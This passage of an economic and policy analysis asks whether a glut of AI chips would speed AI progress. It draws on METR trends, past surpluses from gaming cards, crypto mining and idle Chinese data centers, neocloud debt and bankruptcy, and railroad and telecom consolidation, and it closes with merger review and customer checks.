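nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, suggests a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Perhaps it was getting the same one-time boost a year later. If so, extra agents would be worth less than METR's estimate implies.

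### Whether progress needs compute to keep growing

Whitfill and his coauthors studied what happens when compute grows more slowly. Using OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that AI systems will reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033. If the old trend continued, systems would reach that level in 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

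A crash would slow progress more sharply. If it cut the growth of a developer's research compute from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year, progress would fall to 29% of its previous pace under their formula (ln 1.3 / ln 2.5). A time horizon that had doubled every seven months would take about two years to double. The slowdown is only slightly smaller if the number of researchers grows separately. On their estimates, halving the growth of compute would then slow progress by about 45% instead of 50%.

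The paper's main model assumes that experiments are the only limit on algorithmic progress. It therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. The paper acknowledges that its forecast holds only until such a process begins.

Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on that assumption. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's newer data show time horizons doubling about every three and a half months, twice as fast as before. Sales of computing power, however, have grown more slowly since 2024 than they did in 2023. METR's findings at Anthropic also suggest that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute.

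But none of this shows that progress would continue at the same pace if compute stopped growing. Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year while METR measured the acceleration, and the agents that may have caused it need chips too. METR's evidence weakens the claim that progress is strictly proportional to the growth of compute. It is of little use for predicting how fast a developer would progress if its compute grew by only 30% a year, because no leading developer has been in that position lately.

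OpenAI may have used up an overhang in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes how badly 13 OpenAI models predicted unseen code before reinforcement learning. This measure, called loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to enlarge this first stage of training, known as pretraining. Around March it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research, and then used a "compute overhang" in a few quick scale-ups. The whole catch-up took perhaps half a year. gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat and does not claim to have proved it. Help from AI in research could also have contributed. If gw is right, a developer can use up an overhang well before a surplus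 of chips ends. However, OpenAI already had its own clusters and staff, and it was catching up on two years of missed scaling. A developer that suddenly rented other companies' chips would have neither advantage.

### Why a pause might not create an overhang

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for other technologies that suddenly caught up after a pause and found no good example. He suggests several reasons why AI might not catch up either, though their strength differs between a pause and a crash.

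His first reason is that governments rarely lift a ban completely, because the people who won it are still there when it is due to expire and the industry that opposes it has become weaker. In the 1970s, for example, scientists replaced a brief ban on recombinant DNA experiments with strict guidelines. Stein-Perlman replies, in effect, that a limit on AI training could still end suddenly, because a court might strike it down or a government might drop it out of fear of a foreign rival's progress. The political objection doesn't apply to a crash, because developers can rent cheap chips without waiting for a ban to be repealed.

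Heninger also expects investors and talented people to leave a field that a government restricts, and expects the talent to return more slowly than the investors. A limit on only the largest training runs might not drive many away, since developers could keep selling their existing models. A crash is more worrying in this respect because investors would already have left. Developers with steady revenue and the AI divisions of large technology companies would suffer least.

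His third reason is that a pause would reduce demand for AI chips, so chip makers would invest less in better ones. Defenders of the overhang argument can answer that people would still need chips to run existing models, which would sustain much of that demand. In an overbuild the chips already exist, so weaker demand can't prevent the initial jump, though it would produce the later shortfall.

Stein-Perlman describes two simple possibilities after a pause. Developers might catch up with where they would have been, or resume at the old rate and never recover the lost time. He expects something in between. Developers are unlikely to catch up fully because AI progress leads to more progress, for instance by bringing in revenue and data that a paused developer would miss.

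Limits on pretraining could let an overhang build up in training methods, even if no chips sat idle. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss and cross each one only when they could better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic discusses the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Lorica, Anthropic's concerns include that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, and that they would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder.

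The order of fast and slow progress matters for safety research. Stein-Perlman argues that time is most valuable shortly before AI systems become very dangerous, when researchers have powerful models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. Rapid catch-up after a pause could shorten that period. A crash would instead speed progress up first and slow it afterwards. Researchers might gain time overall if very dangerous systems were still several years away, but if such systems were only a few months away, the initial jump could eliminate most of the remaining time.

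## Earlier surpluses of computing chips: gaming, crypto mining and idle Chinese data centers

Jeffrey Heninger's conclusion that technologies rarely catch up after a pause rests on several hundred graphs. For AI Impacts, he searched two collections of data. One has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. The other has 21 case studies, most of which follow record performance. He looked for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. Where he found that shape, he checked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause, and whether a better input had driven the recovery. (Engines are an input for cars, as chips are for AI.)

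The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers set no new record between 1939 and 1947 and made little progress until 1963, when speeds rose extremely fast for two years. The Second World War had turned industry away from racing cars, but it had also produced the jet engine. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service, and a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. The record still did not quite return to its old trend, and it soon stalled again.

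The first jet-powered land speed record came about five years after jet engines went on the market. Most AI chips bought in a glut would be close to obsolete after five years. But Heninger points out that land speed records had little economic or strategic value, so few people spent much money on them. AI developers would presumably move faster.

The capacity of optical cables also paused and then caught up with its trend, but Heninger did not count this case because the pause had a technical cause. The next generation of cable needed three changes at once. He also considered Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, during which industrial methods kept improving. He found no usable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap.

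This search is only partly relevant to a glut of AI chips, because a glut makes one input to AI research cheap while the research continues. Capability could then rise above its trend without a pause beforehand, and a search for pauses would miss it. Heninger does mention that jumps in technology followed accelerating growth more often than they followed a pause. Earlier surpluses of computing chips are a more direct test.

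### Two gaming cards and a 300,000-fold increase

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for video games. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

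Nvidia released software for general calculation on its graphics cards in 2007, and gamers were buying the cards by the million, but few machine-learning researchers used them before AlexNet. Afterwards, the computing used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, according to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). It had grown 300,000-fold by the time of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind presented in 2017. The two cards that trained AlexNet would have needed about 4,500 years to train AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in chips, would have increased the computing only sevenfold over the same period.

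Epoch AI's later, larger dataset gives a doubling time of about six months since 2010. That is fourfold growth a year instead of more than tenfold, but still far faster than chips improved.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a fuller version of the 2018 analysis, attributes the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most major results used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100, each about five times as fast as before.

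This was a compute overhang, since researchers could have bought far more hardware than they were using. But they took more than five years to use it up, because extra chips helped little until researchers learned to make many chips work on one model. In 2012 few had the systems to train on many GPUs. By 2014 they could do so, but splitting the training data among more chips soon brought diminishing returns. Researchers eased that limit in 2016 and 2017 by using much larger batches of data and automating the search for good network designs. Google's TPUs and faster connections between chips also helped.

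AlexNet raised image recognition performance well above its earlier trend, though this was partly due to a better method. Some of the most important later work used very little compute. By OpenAI's estimates, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about one twenty-thousandth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

The gaming case is weak evidence about an overbuild because there was no glut. Researchers paid ordinary prices for cards that gamers also wanted. A discovery made the existing hardware more useful for AI, whereas a crash would only make hardware cheaper.

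AI has also outgrown that kind of overhang. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. AI developers could therefore expand for years by buying a larger share of what chip makers already produced. In 2026 the largest technology companies were spending about $700 billion a year on AI, and there was no bigger industry whose chips they could take over.

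Earlier slumps in AI funding are misleading precedents for the same reason. OpenAI extended its data back to 1959 and found that booms and busts in AI investment had little effect on the compute researchers used, which doubled about every two years until 2012. For most of that time, researchers relied on computers that other industries had paid to develop. Today, a collapse in AI investment would take away chip makers' largest customers.

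### What happened to the crypto miners' cards

Cryptocurrency mining produced two gluts of graphics cards. Miners earn coins by doing calculations for a currency's network, and graphics cards were good at the calculations required by Ethereum, one of the largest currencies. Ethereum's price collapsed in 2018, and many miners could no longer cover their costs. In September 2022 an upgrade called the Merge changed how Ethereum's network checks transactions and ended mining on it. Miners lost their main source of income from millions of cards at once.

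Nvidia took a $57 million charge in the autumn of 2018 for unsold chips and components. In mid-2022 it took charges of about $1.3 billion, mainly for excess inventory. The 2022 charges came shortly before the Merge, which ended mining on Ethereum, but gamers were also buying less, so mining explains only part of the excess.

CoreWeave was the most important buyer for AI. Its founders began mining cryptocurrency in 2016 with one GPU in a Manhattan office. *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street's A.I. Bellwether* (2025) recounts that when cryptocurrency prices crashed, they raised money to buy as many GPUs as they could from distressed miners, betting that AI would eventually need the chips. CoreWeave says such purchases took it from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands.

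In 2019 CoreWeave bought a company that rendered images for digital artists, a use for GPUs that already had customers. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, later told Fortune (2024) that he and his co-founders had known GPUs could have uses beyond crypto mining but had not realized how big AI would become. One early AI customer ran a text adventure game and needed computing power for inference, according to Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all in on Nvidia to take on big cloud*.

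Probably very little of the mining hardware was fit for training large models. Mining cards work independently, so miners usually connected them with cheap links that were far too slow for a large training run. A typical mining link carried about 1 gigabyte per second in each direction, while the fastest links between Nvidia's data center chips of 2017 carried 150. Large models also need a lot of memory. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and training a model that size takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 2.8 terabytes. That would fill 280 gaming cards with 10 gigabytes each, before counting the data being processed.

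A buyer could move the cards into better servers, but most gaming cards cannot use the fastest links. The buyer would also need a large network, which nobody selling a warehouse of mining cards could supply. According to CoreWeave's 2025 share prospectus, a single cluster of 32,000 GPUs may need about 600 miles of fibre cable and 80,000 connections.

The cards were better suited to rendering and to running small models, though CoreWeave seems to have preferred other hardware even for running models. The game AI Dungeon halved its response time by moving to CoreWeave's V100s, according to Sacra's *CoreWeave V100s halve AI Dungeon latency*. The V100 was an expensive data center chip that few miners would have bought.

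CoreWeave grew mainly by borrowing to buy new chips. Its revenue was only $16 million in 2022, at least three years after it began buying cards from distressed miners, but reached $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024. By the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 GPUs and had arranged $12.9 billion of debt to expand. It gained buildings, experience and a close relationship with Nvidia from its mining years, which helped it obtain scarce chips just as mining ended. CoreWeave was already working in AI before the Merge and concentrated on AI afterward, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum*.

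The surplus helped create a company that later became important to AI, but there is no good reason to think it advanced frontier AI capabilities. Although OpenAI released ChatGPT about eleven weeks after the Merge, it had finished training the underlying model in early 2022, on Microsoft's data center hardware. A buyer of surplus AI chips today, however, would not have to wait several years for AI developers to need them.

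### China's idle data centers

The Chinese glut of 2024 and 2025 is the closest precedent, because the owners had built their data centers for AI. In 2022 the government launched a plan to place data centers in western China, where energy is cheap, to serve eastern cities. After ChatGPT appeared, local officials made AI computing a priority. By 2024 they and their partners had announced more than 500 AI data centers and completed at least 150, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), which summarizes an investigation by Caiwei Chen for *MIT Technology Review*.

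State investment in Chinese data centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to procurement documents cited in a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). By mid-2025, four people familiar with the industry estimated that the centers were using 20% to 30% of their capacity. Chinese news outlets had reported that up to 80% of the newly built capacity was idle. Local governments and investors had cancelled over 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

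Many of the builders knew little about AI and wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans. They also expected government bodies and state-owned firms to become customers. Most planned to rent out groups of GPUs for training, but that market shrank suddenly in early 2025. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download, smaller companies gave up training their own large models. Demand had been weakening even before R1. Of more than 140 companies that registered in 2024 to build large models, only about 10% were still active at the end of the year.

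The same model increased demand for inference, because companies wanted to run it. Many of the new centers were poorly placed for inference. The government had wanted signals to reach users within 20 milliseconds, and many western sites missed that target. Some centers had Nvidia chips and others had Huawei's Ascend chips. The two kinds run different software, so it was hard to combine them into one service. Demand for Nvidia's H20 and H100 chips remained strong throughout.

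### Who used the Chinese surplus

By 2026 high-end chips were in short supply. The monthly rent for an H100 server in the region around Beijing rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to the Chinese financial site CFi. If the server has the usual eight chips, the November rent is roughly $2.30 per chip-hour. Used equipment also gained value. An H200 system that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million yuan over a year later, according to a report cited by TrendForce.

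Higher demand is only part of the reason. TrendForce also cites the rising cost of memory and other components, and US export controls limit how many advanced chips reach China. Even so, anyone who owned idle H100s in early 2025 could probably have rented them out within about a year.

Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that in July 2026 advanced capacity in China was short while some lower- and mid-tier capacity remained underused. Liang blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. In November, a manager at a Shanghai network company, quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), still complained that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". He added that places with cheap power lack customers and that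 capacity sits idle outside peak hours.

Growth in capacity could explain most of the apparent recovery in China's official utilization figures, even if nobody ever rented the old surplus. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that computing facilities nationwide were using 71.4% of their capacity in June 2026. (An EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second.) But AI capacity had grown 177% in a year, according to Xinhua's Korean service, so the capacity that existed in mid-2025 made up only 36% of the 2026 total. If three-quarters of that older capacity had been idle and had stayed idle, it would account for 27% of the 2026 total, which is almost all of the 28.6% that was unused according to the official figure. The comparison is rough, because the official rate covers all kinds of computing facilities, while the estimates from 2025 were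 for the new centers.

Some analysts doubt that the glut was as large as reported. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) call it a lazy assumption that China's data centers are empty. They track more than 1,000 sites with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, and note that published estimates of national capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this data, but such wide disagreement makes any national figure for idle capacity doubtful.

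The government's rescue plan probably contributed little to the recovery, because private demand for the better chips recovered before the planned network was ready. In 2025 officials proposed a state-run cloud service that would pool the idle capacity and sell it, with standard connections nationwide by 2028. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the industry ministry could monitor computing power across the country, but the unified network was still under construction.

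Sixth Tone suggested that the idle centers might eventually be put to use, as unused American fiber was after the dot-com crash. Centers with good chips near customers were soon in use, but many of the others have had little use so far. A surplus in the United States would probably be more useful than the Chinese one, because much of it would consist of recent Nvidia chips in large, well-connected clusters.

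The surplus does not appear to have caused any jump in Chinese AI. R1, the most striking advance of the period, came before the surplus and helped cause it. Chinese developers have since released many strong models, but they kept looking for better chips while weaker ones sat unused in China. By November 2026, Nvidia was restricting how much capacity its partners abroad could rent to Chinese customers, and a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

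## Who is ruined, who buys, and how far the industry consolidates

Many of China's idle data centers had state backing, so their owners could leave them half empty while waiting for customers, but an American neocloud has to pay its lenders every month or quarter. If it can't pay, its chips may pass to a few rich companies or end up serving many small users.

### From a missed payment to a new owner

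A hypothetical neocloud leases a building and fills it with 10,000 B300s, at $50,000 per chip including servers and networking. It borrows 90% of the money at 10% interest and repays it in equal installments over five years. Each chip-hour then costs $1.36 in loan payments, 43 cents for the building and 21 cents to run the chip, so the company needs $2 per chip-hour to cover these costs. Its customers pay $3 per chip-hour under three-year contracts.

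Falling rents don't hurt the company until those contracts end. If the best new offer is then $1.20, the company has 56 cents left for each $1.36 of debt payments after paying for the building and running costs, and it still owes $206 million.

A neocloud that needs smaller loan payments would normally look for a new loan. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects neoclouds to fail when they need to refinance, even if their chips have users. One reason is that life insurers, which do much of the long-term lending to data centers, must hold about nine times as much capital against a bond rated single-B as against one rated A-minus. A neocloud whose rating falls to single-B therefore loses many of its long-term lenders.

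Existing lenders may give the company more time if they expect rents to recover, in which case the chips stay where they are. Otherwise the lenders can seize the chips, or the company can file for Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganizing a business under court supervision. Filing temporarily stops creditors from seizing anything. The company keeps operating and, with the court's permission, can drop contracts that cost too much, such as its lease.

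The court can also approve a sale that gives the buyer the chips free of the old debts. Such a sale takes 30 to 90 days, according to Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy*. Lenders with a claim on the chips can usually bid the debt they are owed instead of cash, which lets them outbid low offers.

At a rent of $1.20, which ruined the company, each chip still earns about $4,900 a year after the building and running costs. If the chips will last three more years, a buyer can pay about $11,800 for each, or $118 million in all, and earn a 12% return. The lenders get back 57% of what the company owed them, and the shareholders get nothing.

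A lower sale price would put pressure on other neoclouds. A buyer who paid only $5,000 a chip could earn the same 12% at a rent of 88 cents. Competitors that still had to repay the original cost of their chips could not match that rent for long, so one bankruptcy could help cause the next.

### What xAI's lenders could have taken

In June 2025, Morgan Stanley offered investors $5 billion of loans and secured notes for xAI, the developer of Grok (Amodeo and Wagner, *Musk's xAI selling $5 billion in debt through Morgan Stanley*, 2025). McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, writes that if xAI defaulted, the lenders could take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs in Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they had recovered their money. The news story she links to does not mention this right, so it remains unconfirmed. Bloomberg's *Musk's X, xAI to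 Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reports that xAI and the social network X were going to repay their debts in full, so the lenders never needed to take over the cluster.

The right to seize a cluster is worth least in a surplus, when lenders are most likely to need it. A later deal shows what that right could be worth. *SpaceXAI Leases Colossus 1 Supercomputer to Anthropic at $5 Billion Annually* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic began renting capacity at Colossus in May 2026, paying about $5 billion a year for more than 220,000 GPUs, or about $2.60 per GPU-hour. At that price, lenders who had seized the cluster could have recovered $5 billion in little more than a year. But if the chips had rented for 40 cents an hour and cost perhaps 16 cents to run, they would have earned only about $460 million a year after running costs. That is less than the $625 million in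 annual interest on $5 billion at 12.5%, the top rate McNulty gives.

Lenders would also need people to run the cluster. McNulty calculates that about 9% of data center GPUs fail each year, or about 50 a day at a site the size of Colossus. The staff who know how to keep the cluster working might leave during a bankruptcy.

xAI's second large deal of 2025 gave lenders a claim on chips alone. A separate company would buy Nvidia processors for a new site, Colossus 2, and lease them to xAI for five years. Verdict reported that it would raise about $7.5 billion from shareholders and up to $12.5 billion from lenders, who would have no claim on xAI's other assets. Shareholders lose their money before lenders do, and here they supplied nearly 40% of the total, compared with 10% to 20% in other recent data center deals, according to Longport. Some prospective lenders still wanted repayment within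 three years (Outlook Business' *xAI in Talks with Valor Equity for $12 B*).

The B300's costs give a rough idea of how well this arrangement would protect a lender. A loan for 62.5% of $50,000 is $31,250 per chip. If the borrower repays a fifth of the loan each year and defaults after two years, it still owes $18,750 per chip. The table shows what a chip with three years of use left would then be worth.

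| Rent after the default | Lender also controls a powered building | Lender pays 43 cents an hour for the building |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $16,500 (88% of the debt) | $7,600 (40%) |
| $0.50 | $6,000 (32%) | Nothing |

If the borrower had been repaying over three years, it would owe only $10,400, and the lender could recover the full amount at a rent of $1, as long as the lender controlled the building.

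The building and its power connection are therefore important collateral. Law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026) warns that AI data centers are expensive to convert to other uses because their cooling and power systems suit dense racks of GPUs. Feeley thinks the grid connection will hold its value even if the chips don't. He points out that the median American power project completed in 2025 took 61 months from application to opening. That figure is for power plants and batteries, so it is only a rough guide to a data center's wait.

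The case of Core Scientific, a cryptocurrency miner, supports Feeley. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, emerged in January 2024 and soon began leasing its powered sites to CoreWeave. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy the company for shares worth about $9 billion, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer. However, the sites had become so valuable because AI companies were desperate for power, and those companies might not be desperate in an AI surplus.

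### Neoclouds in the autumn of 2026

No large company that specializes in AI data centers had filed for bankruptcy by May 2026, according to Compute Law Blog, and none appears to have done so by early December. But several neoclouds were finding it harder or more expensive to raise money.

CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168% in a year to $3.66 billion, but its interest costs of $846 million were four times its operating income (Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). With its bonds trading at distressed yields, the company said it would sell no more unsecured debt at those rates through 2027. It planned to rely on loans tied to particular customer contracts and on about $9 billion of customer deposits and advance payments over three months.

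Banks were preparing one such loan at 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on CoreWeave's own bonds. The customer was Meta, and Ehsan (2026) argues in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* that the gap in rates shows the banks were relying on Meta's credit.

The same arrangement leaves other creditors with less. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) read seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements for *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* and found that each customer's payments go first to the loan for that customer's equipment. The parent company must cover most other costs, including the part of the equipment that the loan does not finance. Under at least one agreement, it must also make up the difference if a customer negotiates a lower price, because the repayments stay the same unless the lenders agree to change them. The principal CoreWeave owes in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to nearly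 $11 billion in three months, and roughly half of it falls outside these loans.

Smaller companies had fewer choices. Nebius borrowed $3.5 billion from Citi for only 364 days, at a rate that rises every 90 days, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Firmus withdrew its planned share listing in October and had to pay up to $550 million in advance for chips by December. Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's site near London a month after Nscale filed to list its shares, though Wheatley's *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026) reports that Nscale's other contracts with Microsoft survived.

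Neocloud takeovers in 2026 could be expansions rather than rescues. Nscale was expanding when it agreed in July to buy Anyscale, a software company, for about $1.65 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack*). In October, Elon Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among the more than 200 neoclouds (quoted in Feeley). SpaceX competes with them, so he had an interest in saying so.

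### Who loses money

If a neocloud failed, its shareholders would probably lose everything and its unsecured bondholders most of their money. Customers that had paid in advance could also lose money, because an advance payment usually gives them only an unsecured claim in bankruptcy. The experts interviewed in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expect the chips to keep running under a new owner and most customers to notice little. Customers that only train models could move to another provider fairly easily, but those running a service for users would find it harder.

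Some of the losses would reach people who never chose to invest in AI. Quinn Emanuel notes that state pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania have put money into a fund that finances data centers for Meta and Oracle. Insurers and banks also have money in the private credit funds that make many of the loans for data centers.

Cloud companies might suffer more than AI developers. A developer can cut its research within weeks if money runs short, while a data center needs years of use to repay its cost. Falling compute rents would also make the developer's remaining work cheaper, so it could keep serving customers on a small budget until investors returned.

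This works only if the developer can stop paying for chips it no longer needs. That would be hard for Anthropic, which has $895 billion of commitments, and for OpenAI, which has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle alone. A developer that shuts down an experiment on chips it has reserved under a take-or-pay contract saves little more than the researchers' salaries.

A developer close to bankruptcy has some bargaining power. Suppose it pays $4 an hour for chips that would now rent for $1. If it went bankrupt and dropped the contract, the cloud company would have an unsecured claim for damages and would have to find a new customer at $1. The cloud company might therefore accept $2 to keep the developer as a customer.

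Developers also depend on cloud companies and chip makers for capital. A cloud company that lost heavily on its data centers might stop investing in developers just when other investors were leaving. The best-placed developers would have contracts that are easy to leave, like Anthropic's with SpaceX, and a lot of cash.

### American railroads after 1893

American railroads expanded from about 93,000 miles in 1880 to 164,000 in 1890, and many of them could not pay their debts after the financial panic of 1893. By mid-1894, courts had put 192 railroads into receivership, which together had nearly a quarter of the country's mileage. Court-appointed receivers kept the trains running while creditors negotiated.

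Bankers, most famously J. P. Morgan, then reorganized the companies. They replaced some of the bonds with preferred shares, which paid a dividend only if the railroad could afford it. They often made shareholders contribute new money to keep a stake. Morgan also liked to give the voting rights to trustees he had chosen, usually for about five years.

Prices at the auctions that completed these reorganizations are a poor guide to what the lines were worth, because the only serious bidder was usually a committee of the railroad's own creditors, which paid largely with the railroad's bonds.

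Railroad ownership became much more concentrated. Morgan combined the lines of one bankrupt group into the Southern Railway in 1894, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of American mileage. Bankruptcy was only one cause. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that rate-fixing agreements between railroads were illegal, which gave rivals a reason to merge instead. Cheap credit after the recovery helped pay for the mergers. A company called Northern Securities brought competing lines in the Northwest under one owner, and the Court did not break it up until 1904.

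Private credit funds could take the bankers' role in AI. A fund that had seized clusters from several neoclouds would have good reason to combine them under one operator, because that would require fewer staff and end price competition among the clusters.

### Telecom companies after 2001

WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, after disclosing a large accounting fraud. In 2003 it wrote down its property, equipment and some other assets from $44.8 billion to about $10 billion, or 22 cents on the dollar. It left bankruptcy in 2004 under the name MCI, with its debt reduced from about $41 billion to less than $6 billion.

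Global Crossing, which owned cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Its network had cost more than $15 billion to build, according to Feeley. In December 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a Singaporean state-owned company, bought 61.5% of the reorganized business for $250 million. That price valued the whole company at about $610 million, including its remaining $200 million of debt, or 4 cents per dollar spent on the network.

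At first, bankruptcy kept competitors in the market. Verizon, a large telephone company, argued that WorldCom should be liquidated because it would otherwise emerge from bankruptcy with hardly any debt and undercut honest rivals. Verizon bought WorldCom in January 2006 for about $8.5 billion. A few months earlier, another telephone company, SBC, had bought AT&T and taken its name.

Fibre networks took longer to consolidate. Level 3, a carrier that had survived the crash, bought WilTel in 2005, Broadwing in 2007 and Global Crossing in 2011. CenturyLink, which already owned Qwest, bought Level 3 in 2017. CenturyLink thus ended up with at least five of the long-distance networks that had competed during the boom.

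Access to the surplus fibre spread more widely than ownership of it. In 2003, for example, American universities founded National LambdaRail, a research network that ran on unused fibre from commercial carriers.

### Concentrated owners, scattered users

A similar split seems likely for AI, with fewer companies owning the data centers and many more people renting chips cheaply. A small firm can rent eight GPUs for an afternoon, but it can't easily buy a 50-megawatt building.

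Some of the richest companies could take over sites without winning an auction because they have guaranteed the tenants' leases. Google has promised to cover or take over the leases of the neocloud Fluidstack at several former bitcoin mines if Fluidstack fails. Quinn Emanuel puts these promises at more than $5 billion. According to Feeley, Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's leases in Ohio. A guarantor that has to pay anyway has good reason to take over the site.

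But in a severe surplus, these companies would have idle chips of their own and less interest in buying more. They might buy only the sites with the best power connections, or wait for competitors to close and then take their customers. The industry would still become more concentrated, but in the meantime the cheapest chips could go to lenders, foreign investors or smaller cloud companies.

The chips may also be too short-lived for the slower kind of consolidation. Seven groups took thirteen years to gain control of most American railroad mileage, and CenturyLink bought Level 3 fifteen years after Global Crossing's bankruptcy. Today's chips will be obsolete long before that much time has passed, so slow consolidation in AI would mainly affect who owns the sites and has the customers when the next generation of chips arrives.

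### Which foreign buyers governments would allow

The American government can also decide who buys. Singapore Technologies Telemedia had planned to share its stake in Global Crossing with Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews such deals for security risks, worried about Hutchison's ties to China. Hutchison offered to give up any active role, but the officials were not satisfied, and Hutchison withdrew in April 2003. The Singaporean company took the whole stake and accepted security conditions on how Global Crossing ran its American network. President George W. Bush approved the purchase that September.

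The sale of Global Crossing closed sixteen months after the two companies agreed to buy it. That delay made little difference to cables that would last for decades, but it would use up a third of the life of a chip worth running for four years. The law now sets deadlines that should normally end a review in three or four months, but companies can withdraw and file again, which restarts the deadlines.

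Under present rules, American companies could buy surplus chips in the United States subject only to ordinary merger law. Investors from allied countries or the Gulf could probably buy a data center there too, perhaps with security conditions like those placed on the sale of Global Crossing. A Chinese buyer would almost certainly fail the national security review. Moving the chips abroad would not help, because US export rules since 2023 have required a license to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese parents, even outside China.

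Renting chips is harder to control than buying them, because the chips never move. The ban on Chinese companies remotely using advanced chips in Southeast Asia can work only if the chips' owners know who their customers are.

### Merger review

Competition authorities could stop the largest companies from buying every failing rival. American courts allow an otherwise illegal merger if the target is failing, cannot reorganize in bankruptcy and has no other reasonable buyer. The authorities treat almost any offer above liquidation value as reasonable, even if it is far below the competitor's bid. During a glut, used chips might have very little liquidation value, so a hyperscaler could rarely use this exception if a smaller company also made an offer.

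The main objection to strict merger review is that it would hurt creditors and might leave chips unused. If a hyperscaler offers $100 million for a neocloud and a smaller company offers $40 million, blocking the sale to the hyperscaler costs the lenders $60 million, and the smaller company might still fail a year later. Lenders who expected this would charge neoclouds more from the start. Merger law also has little effect on a hyperscaler that hires a neocloud's staff and signs up its customers without buying it.

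*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, proposes a broader rule that would prevent companies such as Google from both owning data centers and developing AI models. But if the rule took effect during a crash, it could exclude several of the buyers with the most cash.

### Customer checks

If cheap chips reached many small users, governments could require compute providers to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained large models capable of assisting cyberattacks.

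A surplus would make such checks more important, because it would let people with little money do large amounts of training. A cluster of 1,000 B300s running for 90 days at 40% of its peak speed would perform about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than a third of what Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Renting that cluster would cost about $23 million at the rents of late November 2026, but less than $1 million at 40 cents per chip per hour.

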